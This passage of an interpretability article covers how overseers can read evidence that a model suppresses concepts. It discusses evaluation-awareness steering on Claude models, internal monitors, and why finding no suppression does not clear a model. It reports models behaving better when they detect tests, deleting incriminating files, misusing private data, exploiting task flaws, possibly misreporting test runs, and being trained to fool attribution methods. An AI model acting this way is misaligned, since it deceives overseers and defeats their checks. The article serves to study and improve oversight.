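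Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, also found that a banned word could become more likely. They gave nine models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by distracting text. The effect was strongest when the text was about a related topic and weakest when it repeated earlier content. They then disabled attention heads one at a time and found that about 27 percent had been raising the banned word's probability and 30 percent had been lowering it. But their comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word X, so the increase could come from ordinary copying of a recently mentioned word rather than from the "do not".

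Researchers can also weaken a concept without mentioning a ban. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. With no information about the forbidden words, 34.0 percent of the model's descriptions followed the rules. Steering it away from internal features for those words raised this to 55.7 percent, while listing the words in the prompt raised it to 91.2 percent. The features had some influence, but the model often used a forbidden word even when its feature had been weakened.

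### Telling the three states apart

In the loaf of bread example, an experimenter can first ask the question without banning "knife". If the model is still unlikely to say "knife", there may be nothing to suppress. If it is likely to, the experimenter can restore the ban, read the model's activity as it writes "Tear it into pieces", and compare that with its activity on two other prompts. One mentions knives without banning them, as in "The knives are in the drawer", and the other bans something unrelated, such as plates.

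The experimenter can then make two changes to the model. One is to exchange the internal direction for "knife" with the one for "scissors", which the ban doesn't cover. The other is to stop the last few layers from reading the ban, with the usual controls for ablation. The three states lead to different predictions:

| Test | Not represented | Represented but withheld | Represented as negated |
|---|---|---|---|
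| Read the activity during the answer | No more "knife" than in the comparison prompts | "Knife" in the middle layers, fading by the last | "Hands" or "tear", perhaps along with "knife" |
| Exchange "knife" for "scissors" | Little change | "Scissors" becomes more likely | "Tear" stays likely |
| Block the ban in the last layers | Little change | The logit of "knife" rises | Little change |

Another test for negation is to block attention to the ban in the middle layers, where the negation study found that models construct the alternative. This should lower the logits of "tear" and "hands", even if the logit of "knife" hardly changes. If those two logits fall and the logit of "knife" rises, the model may be using both mechanisms, as Llama and Mistral did with "not an amphibian".

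## How should an overseer use evidence of what a model is steering away from?

An overseer, such as a safety team at an AI company or an outside auditor, usually cares more about a model's conduct than about single words. Suppose a coding model reports that it has run all the tests on a program. The overseer finds that something inside the model was inhibiting a "deception" feature as it wrote the report. This finding has at least three possible explanations.

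If a "deception" feature is inhibited while a model reports on a program, the model may have been choosing a true report over a false one. It may also have been hiding a deception. If the feature promotes words like "lie" and "pretend", inhibiting it would keep an admission out of the report. Or deception may only have been the topic. For example, the program might detect fraud, and other features might inhibit the "deception" feature because nobody in the conversation was deceiving anyone.

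The feature's label adds to the uncertainty, because researchers usually choose it by looking at texts that activate the feature, and a feature that responds to lies may also respond to fiction. One of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) has a section on "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". In the coding example, the overseer would learn more by checking the logs to see whether the tests ran.

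Even when an experiment confirms the suppression, its meaning can remain unclear. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer reduced accuracy to 48.1 percent. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature, which made attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Steering against that refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93 percent.

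One could call this either a clumsy refusal to help someone do harm or deception, because the model gave wrong answers without saying that it was refusing. Its accuracy of about half doesn't show that it chose wrong answers deliberately, since guessing between two answers would give the same result. The model may instead have lost track of the correct answer. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

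### How much should the signal change an estimate?

The value of such a signal depends on how common deception is and on how often the signal appears in harmless cases. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's reports are deceptive, and that a monitor detects suppression of the "deception" feature in 60 percent of deceptive reports and 20 percent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 reports, the overseer would see:

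| | Suppression seen | Not seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reports | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless reports | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| All reports | 2,040 | 7,960 | 10,000 |

If the monitor detects suppression, the probability of deception is 60 / 2,040, or about 3 percent. The signal is three times as common in deceptive reports as in harmless ones, but the probability is still low because harmless reports are far more numerous.

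The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (0.60 / 0.20)

The odds are 1 to 99 before the signal, so they are 3 to 99 after it. If the overseer had other reasons to put the probability at 10 percent, the signal would raise it to 25 percent.

How often the monitor detects suppression in harmless reports matters most. If it did so in only 1 percent of them, an alarm would mean a 38 percent chance of deception. If the rate were 60 percent, as in deceptive reports, an alarm wouldn't change the estimated chance of deception. An overseer who has looked only at suspicious cases doesn't know this rate. Several alarms from the same report don't necessarily help, because they may all have the same innocent cause.

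A 3 percent probability can still be useful. An overseer with time to check 2,040 reports would find about 20 deceptive ones by choosing reports at random, but 60 by choosing the ones with alarms.

### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters to overseers because a model may avoid bad behaviour only during tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported lower rates of misaligned behaviour than for earlier models. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

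Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment that inhibited evaluation awareness to test whether it was suppressing bad behaviour. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activity for "The following is a real scenario" from the activity for "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then steered the model against one direction at a time, at every token.

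The main test used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by giving it a chance to delete evidence against itself. The table compares this test with two others.

| Test | Said it might be a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with awareness inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
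| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and inhibiting some of them led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. Mentions of tests fell by less and the model took no misaligned actions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

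The control was less complete for the four directions derived from pairs of prompts. The researchers matched the random features in size to the chosen autoencoder features but scaled the prompt-pair directions differently. A random direction of the same size as each of those four would have been a fairer comparison.

The 8–9 percent figure shows that misaligned behaviour was possible under this steering, not how often it happens in real use. It is the highest result from 14 directions, and most of the others gave between 0 and 5 percent. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without making the output incoherent.

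In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers inhibited a direction associated with being tested, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken evaluation awareness contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning aloud about it, which was unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

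A further experiment used 50 prompts with an AI auditor that invented scenarios and talked to the model. Inhibiting the "Fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than inhibiting random features did. In one scenario, the steered model trained a content filter on private user data marked "Do Not Use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, not from it starting to pursue harmful goals of its own.

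Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that it does so without steering. To test this, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model unsteered, ten times on each honeypot, and checked whether the activity of four of the features predicted its behaviour. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly, and most of the variation between runs had other causes.

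A model isn't necessarily scheming even if evaluation awareness prevents some of its misbehaviour. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The chosen directions might also mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting them would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

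Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the research sabotage tests. Sonnet 4.5 had lower rates on both, even with its evaluation awareness inhibited. This is good evidence that some of its improvement did not depend on recognising tests, at least in these scenarios.

### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Anthropic has run an inhibition test on at least one other model and has continued to look for evaluation awareness in newer ones. In 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

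The results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

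cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A 43 percent share could mean that the model often behaved better because it recognised a test, or that it often did something harmless, such as commenting on an unrealistic detail. The objection is a strong one. A judge who connects a readout to a choice is interpreting a transcript, and only a comparison with and without the awareness would show what difference it made.

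An overseer can make one such comparison without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

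The change for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative. Peralice also chose the line because it seemed the most telling of several earlier variations, and it is much more explicit than the hints in most tests. An overseer who repeats the experiment should add an unrelated line of similar length to other runs, to check whether the mention of a benchmark causes the drop.

peralice also tried a coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. Fable 5.2 exploited them, although it had cheated in almost none of the runs in most of peralice's honeypot environments. One task is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that good behaviour on honeypots carries over to other work.

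### How reliable are internal monitors?

Interest in monitors that read models' internal activity has grown partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to explain whole networks towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including internal monitors.

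One way to read a model's internal activity is to translate it into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes a piece of the original model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

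A sentence can express distinctions that a single feature's score cannot, such as whether the model is considering a lie or discussing one. But the training rewards a description for helping the second copy, whether or not the description is true, so a plausible description can be wrong. When the method suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 privately believed it was in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

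They also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI agents that used the descriptions investigated the model more successfully than agents without them. An overseer can use models with known faults to estimate the first rate in the invented example, the 60 percent, and models without the fault, given the same prompts, to estimate the 20 percent. Both estimates could be too optimistic, since faults that arise in ordinary training may look different from planted ones.

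Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate, and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. Until an overseer knows how often such a monitor misses problems or raises false alarms, the monitor can supplement other checks but should not replace them.

### When is a signal enough to act on?

Researchers disagree about how much weight internal evidence deserves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) regard the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a success. They write that Anthropic's alignment tests had stopped working because the model recognised them, and that steering partly repaired the tests by revealing misalignment at a rate of roughly 8 percent. Without the internal evidence, overseers might have taken the zero rate measured without steering to mean that the problem was solved.

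Their account goes further than the experiment. They describe the model as deliberately choosing ethical actions to pass, but Anthropic found that strategic deception was not needed to explain the result. They also treat the figure of roughly 8 percent as a measurement of a hidden rate, when it was the effect of the most disruptive directions. But they are right that the auditors learned where to look from the internal evidence.

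On the stricter view, such evidence should not count against a model until a behavioural or causal test supports it. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which they consider a widespread mistake in applied work. They also think a method that barely responds to changes in the model's weights should not be used alone to support strong claims about the model's reasoning. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues also support this view, since the sign of a score can't answer some questions that a direct test can.

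The stricter position is right about drawing conclusions but too strict about choosing what to investigate. In the invented example, suppose the overseer follows up all 2,040 alarms with a causal test that flags 50 percent of deceptive reports and 2 percent of harmless ones, and that the two tests' errors are unrelated. The causal test would flag 30 deceptive reports and about 40 harmless ones, so a flagged report would have a 43 percent probability of being deceptive, up from 3 percent with the first signal alone. The causal test supplies most of that evidence, but the first signal makes the work manageable by reducing the number of reports to test.

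How much evidence an overseer needs also depends on the action being considered. Suppose a model is about to delete a file, a human check takes one minute, and repairing a bad deletion takes 100. If the probability of a bad deletion is 1 percent, the expected repair time is one minute, the same as the check. At 3 percent, it is three minutes, so the check is clearly worthwhile. But a 3 percent probability would be a poor reason to withdraw the model or tell the public that it is deceptive.

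### What should a report of suppression include?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers the target output, the baseline and how the analyst displays signs. It does not list random controls or comparison inputs as separate items, and it leaves out research on models' internal components, so an overseer who reads claims about suppression needs some additional checks. The table combines three checklist items with three from the experiments on removing components, and applies them to the honeypot test of Sonnet 4.5.

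| Item | What the analyst should state | Sonnet 4.5 honeypot test |
|---|---|---|
| Target output | The number to explain | Share of 100 prompts that led to a misaligned action |
| Baseline | What the result is relative to | The same model without steering, at 0% |
| Sign convention | What plus and minus mean, and whether the display keeps both | An increase under inhibition means that the direction had been holding misaligned actions down |
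| Intervention | What the analyst changed, where and how strongly | Steering against one direction at every token, with a strength chosen by trial and error |
| Random control | The effect of an equally large change to random components | No misaligned actions with ten random features |
| Comparison inputs | The effect on inputs where the explanation predicts a different result | Smaller effects on research sabotage and none on financial crimes |

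Adding ordinary tasks to the last row would be useful. If steering also made the model worse at summarising a report, damaged reasoning would be a more likely explanation for the deleted files. The researchers excluded garbled transcripts, but they acknowledge that the field needs more systematic ways to measure such damage.

For attributions to input features, the stated sign convention should cover any processing of the scores before display. Sarpong and Commey ask analysts to state whether they clipped, normalised or smoothed the scores, or took their absolute values. They also ask for the number of samples and some measure of uncertainty, which are especially important for a score close to zero because its sign may change from one run to the next.

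Sarpong and Commey's advice on conflicting methods also applies to conflicting signs. If one analyst finds that a word counted against an answer and another finds the opposite, they should first check that they explained the same output and divided the input into the same features. The analysts should then compare their baselines and estimate the error in each calculation. The methods really disagree only if none of these checks explains the difference. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

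### How people read the minus sign

A complete report can still mislead readers who take "−3" to mean that the model considered a word and rejected it. Most evaluations of attribution methods do not test for this misreading, because they measure how well the scores predict the model's behaviour and involve no human readers. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations in which experts use attributions in their work are still rare, though they are often the most relevant to decisions.

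An overseer can't verify an attribution map just by comparing it with human judgements, because the map may match the region a doctor would mark on a scan even if the model relied on something else. Yin and Neubig's user study, in which people predicted a model's choice between two words, was a better test, but it did not establish whether people understand what a negative score implies about removing a word.

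A direct study could give readers a signed map and ask them what would happen to the output if a given feature were removed. Some examples should come from models where the sign is misleading, such as the function −2a − 2b + 3ab, where removing a feature with a negative score lowers the output. The study could then compare readers who see only the map with readers who also see its target output and baseline. If both groups make the same mistakes, better reporting alone won't solve the problem.

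### Why finding no suppression does not clear a model

In the invented example, the monitor detects no suppression in 40 of the 100 deceptive reports. A report without an alarm therefore has a 0.5 percent probability of being deceptive, half the probability before monitoring. That is some reassurance, but much less than "no suppression found" might suggest.

A model can also mislead people without suppressing anything. It may repeat a falsehood from its training data with no features pushing against it, or strongly promote a false answer without suppressing the true one. A search for suppression would correctly find none in these cases.

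Alternatively, the tool may miss suppression that is present. Attribution graphs usually leave out inactive features and the causes of attention, so a graph of Haiku's wrong answers could miss how the refusal feature turned attention away from the correct answer. Removing a single suppressor may have little effect if another takes over.

Someone may even have designed the model to look harmless. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues trained a model that discriminates on real data but gets innocent-looking explanations from SHAP and LIME, another common attribution method. Both methods query the model with altered inputs that are often unrealistic, so the model can detect these queries and respond to them differently. Other researchers have made tiny changes to an input that left the prediction nearly the same but greatly changed its attribution map.

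A clean result also covers only the situations in the test. Anthropic concludes that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in real use. Small tests can miss misbehaviour by chance. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of situations, a test of 50 randomly chosen situations has a 36 percent chance of including none of them.

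An overseer can make a negative result more informative by first testing the search on models known to suppress information. Researchers could train models to withhold particular facts, confirm by intervention how they do it, and mix them with ordinary models. If the search finds the suppression in 12 of 20 models trained to withhold facts, it misses 40% of the planted cases, and it may miss a larger share of cases that arise naturally.
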